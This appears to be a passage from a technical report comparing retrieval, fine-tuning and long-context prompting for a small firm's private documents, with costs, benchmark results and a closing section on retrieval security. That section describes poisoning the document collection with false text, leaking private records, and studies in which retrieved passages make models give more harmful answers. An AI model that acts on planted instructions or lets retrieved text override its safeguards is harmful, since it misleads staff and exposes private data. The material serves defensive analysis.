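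At the prices used here, asking GPT-4o about a ticket costs about 0.15 cents without retrieval and about 1.2 cents with ten retrieved tickets in the prompt. This difference is small compared with the cost of wrong answers. Suppose that retrieval raises accuracy from 5% to 80%, that each attempt has another $0.10 in costs, and that after a wrong answer users try again half the time and otherwise find the answer by hand for $1. With retrieval, a correct answer costs an average of (0.012 + 0.10 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = $0.24. Without retrieval, it costs $1.10, which is more than finding the answer by hand.

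Rearranging the formula shows that the system costs more than manual work whenever S is below (G + V)/H, however often users try again. Here that threshold is about 10%. On the quality tickets, the unaided model cost $1.43 per correct answer. At these prices, a cost that high means the model was right at most about 7% of the time. The cost was about as high after fine-tuning.

Hosting a fine-tuned model can cost far more than training it. Training GPT-4o on all the ticket questions costs about $14, but the study's price list also includes $1.70 for every hour that a fine-tuned model is available, or $286 a week. If the example firm's staff asked 500 questions a week, hosting would add 57 cents to the cost of each one. Pricing plans differ, and the charge per question would be very small for a firm with heavy traffic.

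This comparison appeared in 2026 but used models from 2024, so its prices and exact margins are out of date. Its training data also included only about six questions for each manual section and three for each ticket, far fewer than the hundreds of varied statements that Yang and colleagues think a model needs.

### Writing more text before training

Yang and colleagues' own solution to this shortage was to have a language model write more varied text about each document. In their method, EntiGraph, the model first lists the people, places, things and concepts in a document. Then it takes two or three items from the list at a time and writes a text about how they are related in that document. From the travel policy, it might list "form T-12", "travel desk" and "30-day deadline", then write about the form and the deadline, the desk and the form, and so on. A list of 20 items has 190 pairs and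 1,140 triples, so even a short document yields a lot of different text.

The researchers used GPT-4 to expand the 1.3 million tokens of articles into 455 million, then trained Llama 3 8B on the result while replaying general text. The table gives the accuracy on the same multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Without the articles | With the articles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% (retrieval) |
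| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.2% | 62.6% (retrieval) |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% (whole article in the prompt) |

Training on synthetic text raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, which is 80% of the 20.9-point gain from retrieval. Combining the two improved on retrieval alone by only 2.2 points. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. Training on simple paraphrases of the articles improved accuracy much more slowly.

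It may seem odd that a model can learn more from text that contains no new information. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified model of documents as a network of linked items. If one sentence links A to B and another links B to C, a model trained on both may learn those two links without ever learning that A is related to C. A synthetic text about A and C states the connection outright. In their simplified model, the share of links learned after t synthetic texts is approximately

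p + C(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ), summed over groups of links k

Here p is the share of links that the documents state directly, and C is the share that a reader could work out from them. Each group k makes up a share μ(k) of those links, and aₖ is the chance that one more synthetic text supplies a given link in the group. The synthetic texts supply easy links sooner than rare ones, so progress slows and eventually stops. Rewriting the documents cannot supply a fact that does not follow from them.

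One objection is that the small model may simply have absorbed GPT-4's knowledge. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B write the synthetic text. Accuracy was lower but rose at the same rate, and with 334 million tokens the trained model still beat GPT-4 answering without the articles. The method also raised accuracy from 48.3% to 53.9% on 15 lecture transcripts totalling 124,000 tokens.

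The writing model can also make things up. Yang and colleagues checked 150 synthetic sentences by hand. About half were matters of interpretation, and the articles supported 94% of the rest. That may be good enough for short stories, but if one in 18 factual statements about the firm's contracts were unsupported, the model trained on them would learn errors that aren't in the contracts.

Later work strengthened the case for training. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that synthetic questions mostly teach a model how to recall what it has learned, while synthetic documents mostly teach it the facts. Trained on an equal mix of the two, totalling 700 million tokens, Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.0% on the same set of articles, 2.6% better than retrieval in relative terms. When the model writing the documents was also asked to focus each one on a particular question,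 trained models beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3 8B on questions about company financial reports, which are closer to the example firm's records than short stories are.

The writing method can be simple. Tang and colleagues matched or beat EntiGraph at the same scale using seven fixed prompts, which asked for texts such as a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. On 200 Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose from 58.2% with five rewritten versions of each passage to 70.7% with 27.

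If the example firm expanded its documents as much as Yang and colleagues did, it would have to generate 210 million tokens. At the $11 per million that BMW's researchers listed for GPT-4o's output, generating them would alone cost about $2,300. Larger models need less text. Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 14 billion weights matches retrieval after training on 102 times the original text, compared with 813 times for one with 1.7 billion. But the firm would have to repeat part of this work whenever a policy changed, while a retrieval index would need only a few new chunks.

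In the EntiGraph tests, retrieval found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so Llama 3 8B's remaining mistakes came mostly from how it used the text it was given. GPT-4 with the whole article, shown in the last row of the table, scored 23 points higher than the trained Llama model with retrieval. If answers are poor even though the right passages are in the prompt, a firm should try a stronger ready-made model before it considers training, because changing models is simpler.

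### Questions that no single passage answers

Training has a more distinctive advantage when a question depends on connections across many documents. For example, an employee might ask which kinds of dispute the firm usually settles and which it fights. No single contract or email contains the answer, and five retrieved chunks may be too few to reveal the pattern.

Nayudu and colleagues ran a small test of such questions on three public collections of personal notes. For each collection, they trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100 questions and answers, and compared it with a retrieval system that gave three passages to the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini also judged the answers, which were not labelled by system. Retrieval won 57.8% of comparisons on looking up stated facts, 58.9% on combining information from the notes, and 66.7% on imitating the writer's style.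 The fine-tuned model won 25 of 30 comparisons on questions that required inferring the writer's outlook or recurring values.

Chance would almost never produce a result that lopsided, but there are other reasons for caution. Nayudu and colleagues work for a company with a patent pending on a fine-tuning method, they trained each model only once, and the judge was a language model. The training loss ended between 4.9 and 5.3. If that is the usual average per token, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability below 1%, which is very poor and hard to reconcile with insight into someone's values. The retrieval system may have lost partly because it stuck to its passages, which did not contain an answer, while the trained model answered anyway.

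In a more controlled experiment, however, reported in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave models the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Models generally drew more inferences from facts in the prompt, including reversed statements and simple logical deductions, although fine-tuning could handle some reversals when the facts formed part of a larger body of knowledge. Fine-tuning improved when they had a model write down inferences from facts in its prompt and added these to the training data, and EntiGraph relies on much the same idea. So a model can reason well about facts in its prompt, and the difficulty with broad questions is getting all the relevant facts into the prompt.

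Training also does well in fields with a large literature. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a 4-billion-weight model tuned for medicine answered US medical licensing questions significantly better than a general model of the same size with retrieval from textbook-style material. Retrieval did not significantly help either model. This result is useful to a hospital choosing between ready-made models, but it is weak evidence about training on a few hundred private documents.

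### Matching the method to the need

Retrieval suits facts that appear only once, change often or need a source the reader can check. Most of what the example firm's staff will ask involves facts like these. Retrieval also lets the firm remove a document later, which is much easier than deleting what a model has memorised.

Training is better suited to a skill or habit that the model needs in every task. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) reports on small models trained with LoRA to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. They identified the possible meanings better than larger models that had only instructions, and they kept their lead in banking and telecommunications, which were outside the four subjects used in training. Han and colleagues also found that training a model on synthetic questions about medical records helped it answer questions about unrelated stories. Unlike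 a fact such as the 30-day deadline, a skill can carry over to new documents, so a firm may be able to use a model that someone else has trained. It is less certain that training can teach style, because in Nayudu and colleagues' test a hundred examples were not enough for a very small model to imitate a writer well.

Combining training with retrieval makes sense when retrieval often misses the right passage, or when a specialised vocabulary confuses the model. Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, trained a model on questions that came sometimes with the right passage and sometimes only with irrelevant ones. A model doesn't need to learn an answer that is always in its prompt, but it may learn to ignore the prompt if the right passage is never there. They also gave each question up to five differently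 worded answers. On two technical manuals, the model's answers contained up to 10% more of the expected words, in relative terms, than those produced by earlier methods of training for retrieval. Han and colleagues also found that, with retrieval, their trained models did 9.1% better on average than untrained ones.

The example firm should start with retrieval and a strong ready-made model. If its tests keep showing the same failure, it can check whether the right passage was in the prompt. If the passage was missing, the firm should improve its search. If the model had the passage but used it badly, the firm should try a clearer instruction or a stronger model. Training becomes worthwhile if the failure persists after that and the firm can collect or generate a few thousand good examples of what the model should have done.

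## How well does retrieval work on a small collection, and when is another method better?

A retrieval system has to find the right passage, and the model then has to use it. In the EntiGraph tests, Llama 3 8B often failed at the second step. A firm needs to know which step failed before it changes anything. This is easier for a small firm, because one person can search 400 documents to find out.

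### Tracing a wrong answer

Suppose an employee of the example firm asks how long they have to claim back a train ticket, and the system replies "60 days" instead of 30. Whoever maintains the system can check five possible causes in this order:

| Cause | What the check finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is absent from the collection | No current document gives the deadline | Add or update the document |
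| Software cut the chunk badly | The deadline is in one chunk and its subject in another | Cut at paragraph breaks, or add context to each chunk |
| The retriever missed the chunk | Chunk A is intact but not among the five retrieved | Combine two kinds of search, rerank, or retrieve more chunks |
| The model overlooked the chunk | Chunk A was in the prompt, but the answer relies on another passage | Write a clearer instruction or use a stronger model |
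| The model guessed | "60 days" appears in none of the passages | Tell the model to decline, and check answers against the passages |

The firm can tell the last three apart only if it records which chunks the system retrieved for each question. An outdated or falsified document is harder to spot because the answer will match its source.

A retrieval system can give a wrong answer, or none, to one question in eight even when no single step fails more than 6% of the time. If the collection contains the answer to 98% of questions, the retriever finds the right chunk for 94% of those, and the model uses that chunk correctly 95% of the time, the system answers 0.98 × 0.94 × 0.95 = 87.5% of questions correctly.

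Commercial products have had much higher error rates. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, once advertised "hallucination-free" citations from its retrieval system. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal retrieval tools on more than 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly cited a source as support. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. LexisNexis's tool was accurate 65% of the time and Westlaw's 42%. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, often because it declined to answer or cited nothing.

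One reason is that similar wording does not make a legal text applicable. A rule may belong to another jurisdiction, or a later court may have overturned it. On one trial question, the LexisNexis tool applied an abortion-law standard that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. These products are from 2024, so the error rates are probably out of date, but any similarity search can make the same mistake. Last year's travel policy will have almost the same embedding as this year's. The example firm should remove old versions or label them with dates the software can filter by.

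### When the passages do not settle the question

Ideally, a model would decline to answer when the retrieved passages don't contain enough information. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, tested how often models do this. They call the retrieved text sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if the text added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer doesn't have to be true, so an outdated travel policy would count as sufficient.

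Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions by this definition, after finding that it agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Models often gave wrong answers when the text was insufficient, and some did so more often than they declined. Retrieval also made models decline less often overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. This drop is partly welcome, because the models answered more questions correctly with retrieval, but they also gave new wrong answers.

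Blocking every answer for which the retrieved text is insufficient would also remove many correct answers, since the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases. Some questions had only two possible answers, and in others the model's general knowledge filled a gap. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether it was right, and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. Among the remaining answers, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10%. Training models to reply "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

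The model's general knowledge is much less help with private documents, so the example firm loses little by having the system decline questions whose answers aren't in the retrieved passages.

Current models differ widely in how readily they guess when they don't know an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which measures what a model can recall and whether it recognises the gaps in its knowledge. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that runs the test, reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%.

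Accurate models can still guess a lot. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answers about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. A low rate doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model can get one by declining most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

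The example firm can run its own test with 20 questions that its documents do not answer. If the system declines all 20, that is encouraging, but it could still guess on as many as 14% of such questions.

### Repairing the search

If the right chunk exists but doesn't reach the prompt, the firm can combine keyword and embedding search, rerank the results, or add context to each chunk. Anthropic tested these methods together on code, fiction and scientific papers. The table shows the share of relevant passages missing from the top 20 chunks.

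| Search method | Passages missed |
|---|---|
| Embeddings alone | 5.7% |
| Embeddings of chunks with added context | 3.7% |
| The same, combined with BM25 | 2.9% |
| The same, with reranking | 1.9% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes a chunk stating that a company's revenue "grew by 3% over the previous quarter" without naming the company or the quarter. A note added to the chunk, usually 50 to 100 tokens long, supplies both. Anthropic put the one-time cost of adding notes at $1.02 per million tokens of documents. At that rate the example firm would pay about 60 cents, or somewhat more because its chunks are shorter and it would need more notes.

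Reranking can only promote chunks that the first search found, so the shortlist has to be long enough to include the relevant ones. Anthropic reranked 150 chunks and kept 20. A shortlist of 150 would cover 7.5% of the example firm's 2,000 chunks and would probably miss few relevant ones. Anthropic also found that giving the model 20 chunks worked better than giving it 10 or 5, so the firm's five may be too few. Going to 20 would add only 4,500 tokens to each prompt.

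Embeddings also have a mathematical limit, which Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved for systems that give each chunk a single embedding. Suppose that for every possible set of k chunks out of n, some question must put exactly those k at the top. Suppose also that each chunk in the set must beat every other chunk by at least 2γ in cosine similarity. Then the number of values in each embedding, d, must satisfy

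d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k chunks. The proof works by counting how many question embeddings can fit in the available space. Two different sets each contain a chunk that the other lacks, and their questions must rank those two chunks in opposite orders. This forces the two question embeddings, which have length 1, to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the question embeddings therefore never overlap, yet they all lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ balls can fit.

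The example firm has about 265 trillion possible sets of five chunks. With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, the formula gives a minimum of 14 values per embedding, and the firm's embeddings have 256. The true requirement is higher than the minimum. When Weller and colleagues adjusted embeddings directly to fit the answers, without using any text, they needed more than 18 values to retrieve every pair from 100 documents, while the formula gives 4. Even so, the limit matters mainly for much larger collections or for questions that need many chunks at once.

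Embedding models can fail even on a tiny collection. Weller and colleagues wrote 46 short documents, each listing things that one person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. The best embedding models found fewer than 60% of the correct documents in their top two results, and none found all of them even in the top 20. Training an embedding model on similar examples barely helped. BM25 keyword search came close to a perfect score, but its performance fell by more than 89% when synonyms replaced the words in the documents, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. These results are a good reason to use both kinds of search, even on a tiny collection. They also suggest that a single embedding poorly represents a chunk that lists many unrelated items, such as a price list or a staff directory.

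Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, and answered every question correctly.

### Putting the whole collection in the prompt

Long-context prompting skips the search and gives the model every document with every question. This avoids missed passages and keeps each passage with its heading, but the model has to find the relevant sentence in far more text.

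Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* using the manuals of three factory machines, a smaller collection than the example firm's. They asked two small OpenAI models 162 safety questions whose answers experts had checked.

| | Whole manuals | Embedding search | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, GPT-5.4 mini | 75.9% | 67.3% | 62.3% |
| Correct, GPT-5.4 nano | 70.4% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
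| Average input tokens | 247,754 | 8,399 | 8,569 |
| Average cost per question | $0.118 | $0.0045 | $0.0046 |
| Median time | 2.8 s | 4.0 s | 3.6 s |

Across both models, 73.1% of answers were correct with the whole manuals and 65.4% with embedding search. The difference is unlikely to be chance, though it comes from a minority of questions. Of 324 pairs of answers, 52 had a correct answer only with the whole manuals and 27 only with embedding search. In the other 245, both answers were right or both were wrong. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) reported the same pattern with older models. Long-context prompting scored higher on average, but the two methods mostly gave identical answers, including identical mistakes.

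Hamilton and colleagues overcounted errors because their judge, another language model, marked a system wrong when it correctly replied that the manuals did not contain the answer. They also did not test a combination of keyword and embedding search, which might have narrowed the gap.

Whether retrieval or long-context prompting works better depends on the task and the documents. *LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 2,326 test cases with eleven models and found no overall winner. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises results from LaRA and similar tests by type of task. Long-context prompting does better at comparing parts of a text and at complex reasoning, while retrieval does better at looking up facts and at declining to answer when the text contains no answer. Long-context prompting also suits well-structured documents such as financial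 reports, while retrieval copes better with loosely structured ones such as novels.

Giving the model the whole document produced a better answer than retrieval on 18% of LaRA questions for a model with 1.7 billion weights, and on 31% to 36% for one with 4 billion. Retrieval did at least as well on the rest, and Chen and colleagues count it as the right choice there because it needs less computation.

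For the example firm, a prompt with five chunks has about 1,600 tokens, and one with the whole collection has about 600,100, or 375 times as many. The larger prompt would fit in some current models, since Hamilton and colleagues give GPT-5.5's context window as up to 1.05 million tokens. But the firm's collection is three times the limit in Anthropic's 2024 advice, which was to include everything if the collection is under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages.

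### How prompt caching changes the cost

Hamilton and colleagues calculated costs with every token at full price, but a firm that sends the same documents each time can pay much less. A model computes intermediate values for each token in a prompt, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin with the same text therefore share the values for that text. With prompt caching, the provider stores these values and reuses them for the next question. Anthropic reported that this cut costs by up to 90% and waiting time by more than half.

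For prompt caching to work, the documents have to come first and the question last, because a change anywhere in the prompt invalidates everything cached after it. Documents that change often should go after the stable ones. Caching does little for retrieval because the retrieved chunks differ from question to question. Providers also keep cached values only for a limited time.

According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens. Writing to the cache costs 25% more than that, and reading from it costs 90% less. Storing the example firm's collection would cost $7.50 and each later question $0.60, compared with $6.00 per question without caching. Caching is cheaper by the second question, with a total of $8.10 instead of $12.00. The table assumes 500 questions a week, ten of which require storing the collection again,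 and no surcharge for long prompts.

| Contents of the prompt | Input cost per question | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| Five chunks | $0.016 | $8 |
| Twenty chunks | $0.061 | $31 |
| Whole collection, with caching | $0.74 on average | $369 |
| Whole collection, without caching | $6.00 | $3,000 |

A firm might well pay $369 a week for better answers about safety or contracts, but probably not for answers about train tickets. Hamilton and colleagues recommend exploring a cheaper compromise, which is to identify the relevant subject first and then load only the documents on that subject. If the firm's travel and personnel policies come to 60,000 tokens, a question about them costs $0.60, or $0.06 from the cache, which is about the cost of 20 retrieved chunks. The model also gets the full text of every one of those policies.

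### Letting the model search more than once

One-pass retrieval searches once, using the words of the question. Some questions need a second search whose terms appear only in the results of the first. Suppose an employee asks whether the firm will pay for a hotel if the last train is cancelled. The travel policy refers to "disruption cover" under the firm's insurance, and the insurance document sets a nightly limit that depends on the employee's grade. The question mentions neither insurance nor grades, so a single search may well find only the travel policy.

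In agentic search, the model writes its own queries for the search program. It reads the results, then either answers or searches again with better terms. Here it could search for "train cancelled hotel", then "disruption cover overnight stay", then "grade hotel limit". Some systems also let the model open a whole document, or search the files with ordinary computer commands.

de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, describe why Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, made this change. The company's first system searched its regulatory filings once per question and gave the model 15,000 to 25,000 tokens of text. If the ranking left out the right chunk, the only remedy was to retrieve even more. In the new system, the model retrieves about five chunks at a time, limits each search to a particular filing or year, and has a second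 model read a full document if the chunks point to it. The logs show 67 chunk searches and only 7 full readings. In six recorded runs on these filings, all successful, the system is far slower than a single search. Recorded runs took a median of 92 seconds, and complex research tasks typically take 10 to 20 minutes.

A larger test, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), used 698 documents for an imaginary bank, totalling 194,562 tokens, which is close to the size of a small firm's collection. Models had to complete 97 customer-service tasks, such as replacing a lost card, by finding the rules and then changing the right records. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort.

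| How GPT-5.2 got the documents | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Whole collection in the prompt | about 12% |
| Repeated embedding search | 23.5% to 24.7% |
| Repeated BM25 search | 24.5% |
| Repeated search with computer commands | 25.5% |
| Only the documents needed, chosen by people | 32.7% |

GPT-5.2 completed twice as many tasks with repeated search as it did when given the whole collection, even though the collection was just under Anthropic's 200,000-token threshold. Hamilton and colleagues found the opposite with the machine manuals. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A safety question needs a few passages from a manual, while the banking tasks needed an average of 18.6 documents each, out of hundreds about similar accounts and cards. Search helped Gemini 3 Pro less. It completed about 12% of tasks with the whole collection and 13% to 16% with search.

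Neither work measures how much the extra rounds contribute. De Costa and colleagues leave a controlled comparison with one-pass retrieval to future research, and Shi and colleagues let every model search as often as it liked. But each search by embedding or BM25 returned only ten documents, so one pass could have supplied at most 54% of what an average task needed.

The results depended heavily on how well a model wrote its queries. With the same embedding model, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the necessary documents and GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%. About 23% of the failures involved inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many models assumed the customer meant credit cards. GPT-5.2 failed two thirds of the tasks even with exactly the right documents, so better search would not have fixed everything.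 OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so these scores understate what current systems can do.

Extra searches take time and money. Models averaged about ten searches per task with embeddings, and almost 29 commands when they searched the files directly. GPT-5.2 took roughly nine times as long as Claude Opus 4.5 to reach a similar score, so a firm should measure time per answer as well as accuracy.

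### Conditions that favour each method

| | Whole collection in the prompt | One-pass retrieval | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of collection | Up to about 200,000 tokens, or more if the budget allows | Any | Any |
| Rate of change | Low, so that the cache remains valid | Any | Any |
| Type of question | Comparison and reasoning across a text | A fact stated in one or two passages | Linked facts in several documents |
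| Number of questions | Few, or many close together with caching | Many | Few, from users who can wait |
| Need for citations | Harder to meet | Easy to meet | Easy to meet, with more sources to check |

Citations are harder to check when the whole collection is in the prompt, because the software can't narrow the source down to a few chunks, so a reader may have to search a long document.

A firm can also combine methods. The simplest way, described in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, is to try retrieval first and give the model the full text only if it replies that the retrieved passages are not enough. This saves most of the cost, but it fails when the model guesses instead. Chen and colleagues therefore have a model choose the method in advance from the question and a brief description of the document. With written guidelines, a large model chose correctly 70% of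 the time, compared with 53% without them. A small model they trained to make this choice costs about $0.00016 per question, less than 1% of the cost of processing a 100,000-token document.

Most of the example firm's questions are about single facts, so one-pass retrieval should be its default, with both kinds of search, reranking and up to 20 chunks. For a question that compares several policies, the system can load those policies in full. Agentic search is slower, but it is worth using for the occasional question that requires going from one document to another, such as the one about the hotel.

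## Does retrieval add risk compared with the model alone or a model trained on the data?

Retrieval creates risks that a model alone does not have. People who can query the system may be able to get at private documents, and anyone who can add text to the collection may be able to change the answers. If the firm instead trains a model on the same documents, it cannot easily remove a document afterwards or limit who learns its contents. Retrieval is therefore safer than training for most private documents, provided the firm controls who can add to the collection and who can search it.

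### Who might attack, and what they want

An attacker's options depend mainly on whether they can add text, ask questions or read the stored files. The example firm must consider four kinds of people.

| Attacker | What they can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Send an email or publish a web page that the firm indexes | A message that gives false bank details for a supplier |
| Employee with editing rights | Add or change documents, and read many of them | A false deadline in the travel policy |
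| Ordinary user | Only ask questions | A question that brings up a colleague's salary |
| Host | Read, copy or alter the stored index | An administrator at a cloud company who copies the contracts |

*Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) treats an outside attacker as the realistic threat to plan for. This attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete the others, and knows no details of the language model. They may know more about the retriever, since they can download the firm's embedding model if it is freely available.

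An attacker's knowledge of the documents also matters. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) classifies attackers by this knowledge and by their access to the model. For example, an employee who has read the real travel policy can imitate its wording and knows what colleagues are likely to ask.

The host may be able to read documents even if it stores only their embeddings. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe embedding inversion, which reconstructs the original data from its embeddings. According to *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), central hosting makes monitoring and rapid patching easier but concentrates sensitive data in one place. A firm with no security staff may still be safer with a competent host than with a neglected server of its own.

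Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sort attackers' aims by the three properties that computer security traditionally protects:

- Integrity: the attacker wants false answers, such as "60 days" instead of 30.
- Availability: the attacker wants the system to refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions, for example every question about expenses.
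- Confidentiality: the attacker wants the system to leak documents, or to reveal that a particular document exists.

Xu and colleagues reviewed 64 attack studies. In 42 of them, the attacker starts by planting material in the collection, and in 16 the attacker tries to extract private content. These are counts of research papers, so they are a poor guide to which attack a firm is most likely to face.

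### Three barriers to a harmful document

To change an answer, a harmful document must enter the collection, resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to include it in the top k results, and mislead the model strongly enough to override what the model learned in training. The last two conditions come from Mu and colleagues.

The chance that a planted document harms a particular answer is therefore a product:

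P(harm) = P(enters) × P(selected, if it entered) × P(changes the answer, if selected)

The probabilities below are invented.

| Case | Enters | Selected | Changes the answer | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's email | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6% |
| The same email, when the firm indexes only approved documents | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| The same email, with a model half as easy to mislead | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3% |
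| An employee's edit to an indexed file | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% |

Halving any one of the probabilities halves the risk, so the firm can start with whichever barrier is easiest to strengthen. For a small firm, that is often the check on what enters the collection, because one person can approve additions to a collection of 400 documents. Researchers have studied this barrier little, and Xu and colleagues found that only four of 56 defence studies mainly protect the collection itself.

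Approval does not protect against an employee who is already allowed to edit the files, and an outsider can try more than once. If ten emails each had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a rule that blocks one email will probably block similar ones.

A small collection also makes it easier for an attacker to get a planted text retrieved. Suppose the retriever picks five chunks from 2,000, and only three genuine chunks concern expenses. A planted text about expenses will probably be among the five picked for a question on that subject, whereas a chunk on a random subject has on average a 0.25% chance of being picked.

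Data can leak even if nobody has planted a document in the collection. The firm itself added the salary list, so an ordinary user can see its contents if the retriever selects it and the model repeats it.

A model used alone has no document collection where an attacker could plant text or find a salary list. The attacker would have to influence the developer's training data or the text that a user types. Researchers have found that retrieval can make a model less safe even without an attacker, when a firm can trust its staff and its documents.

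### Unsafe answers without an attacker

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as for instructions on writing malware. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether models still refuse when they have retrieved documents. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs that a BM25 search had retrieved from English Wikipedia. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

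Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories with unsafe answers rose from seven to all 16. The table separates questions for which all five retrieved paragraphs were safe from those for which at least one was unsafe.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
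|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Llama-3-8B's rate was 7.9% when all the paragraphs were safe and 31.5% when some were unsafe, but all the paragraphs were safe for 94.7% of the questions. Its overall rate is therefore 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 9.2%, and more than four fifths of that comes from questions with safe documents.

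An and colleagues read a sample of these answers. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources. Even one document changed the models' behaviour, and more documents generally made unsafe answers more likely.

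Gemma-7B's low rate was misleading because the model often failed to use the documents. It also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in them.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The prompts with documents also had a different instruction, which may itself have affected the results. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two judging models agreed, so some harmful passages may have remained among the "safe" ones.

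*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated the possible causes more cleanly by testing five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. The study supplied the documents directly, so search quality could not affect the results.

All five models gave harmful answers most often when a document contained what the user had asked for. Ministral, for example, answered 26.0% of the harmful questions correctly on its own and 90.7% with the answer in its prompt. Unrelated documents made every model safer than it was alone, partly because the models replied that the documents lacked the information. A long prompt is therefore not enough to make a model give more harmful answers.

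Documents on the same topic had mixed effects. Three models stayed about as safe or became safer, Phi-4 became slightly less safe, and only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe. Qwen refused one question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents, but answered it when given related documents, even though it noted that they did not contain the answer.

A third test found a more general effect. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight models real web pages related to 320 harmful requests. Even pages that warned against the act raised harmful compliance by an average of 25% compared with no page. The effect was strong only when the pages were relevant, and retrievers are designed to find relevant pages. Four of the eight models were versions of Qwen2.5, the family that stood out in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, so the average may overstate the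 effect for other models.

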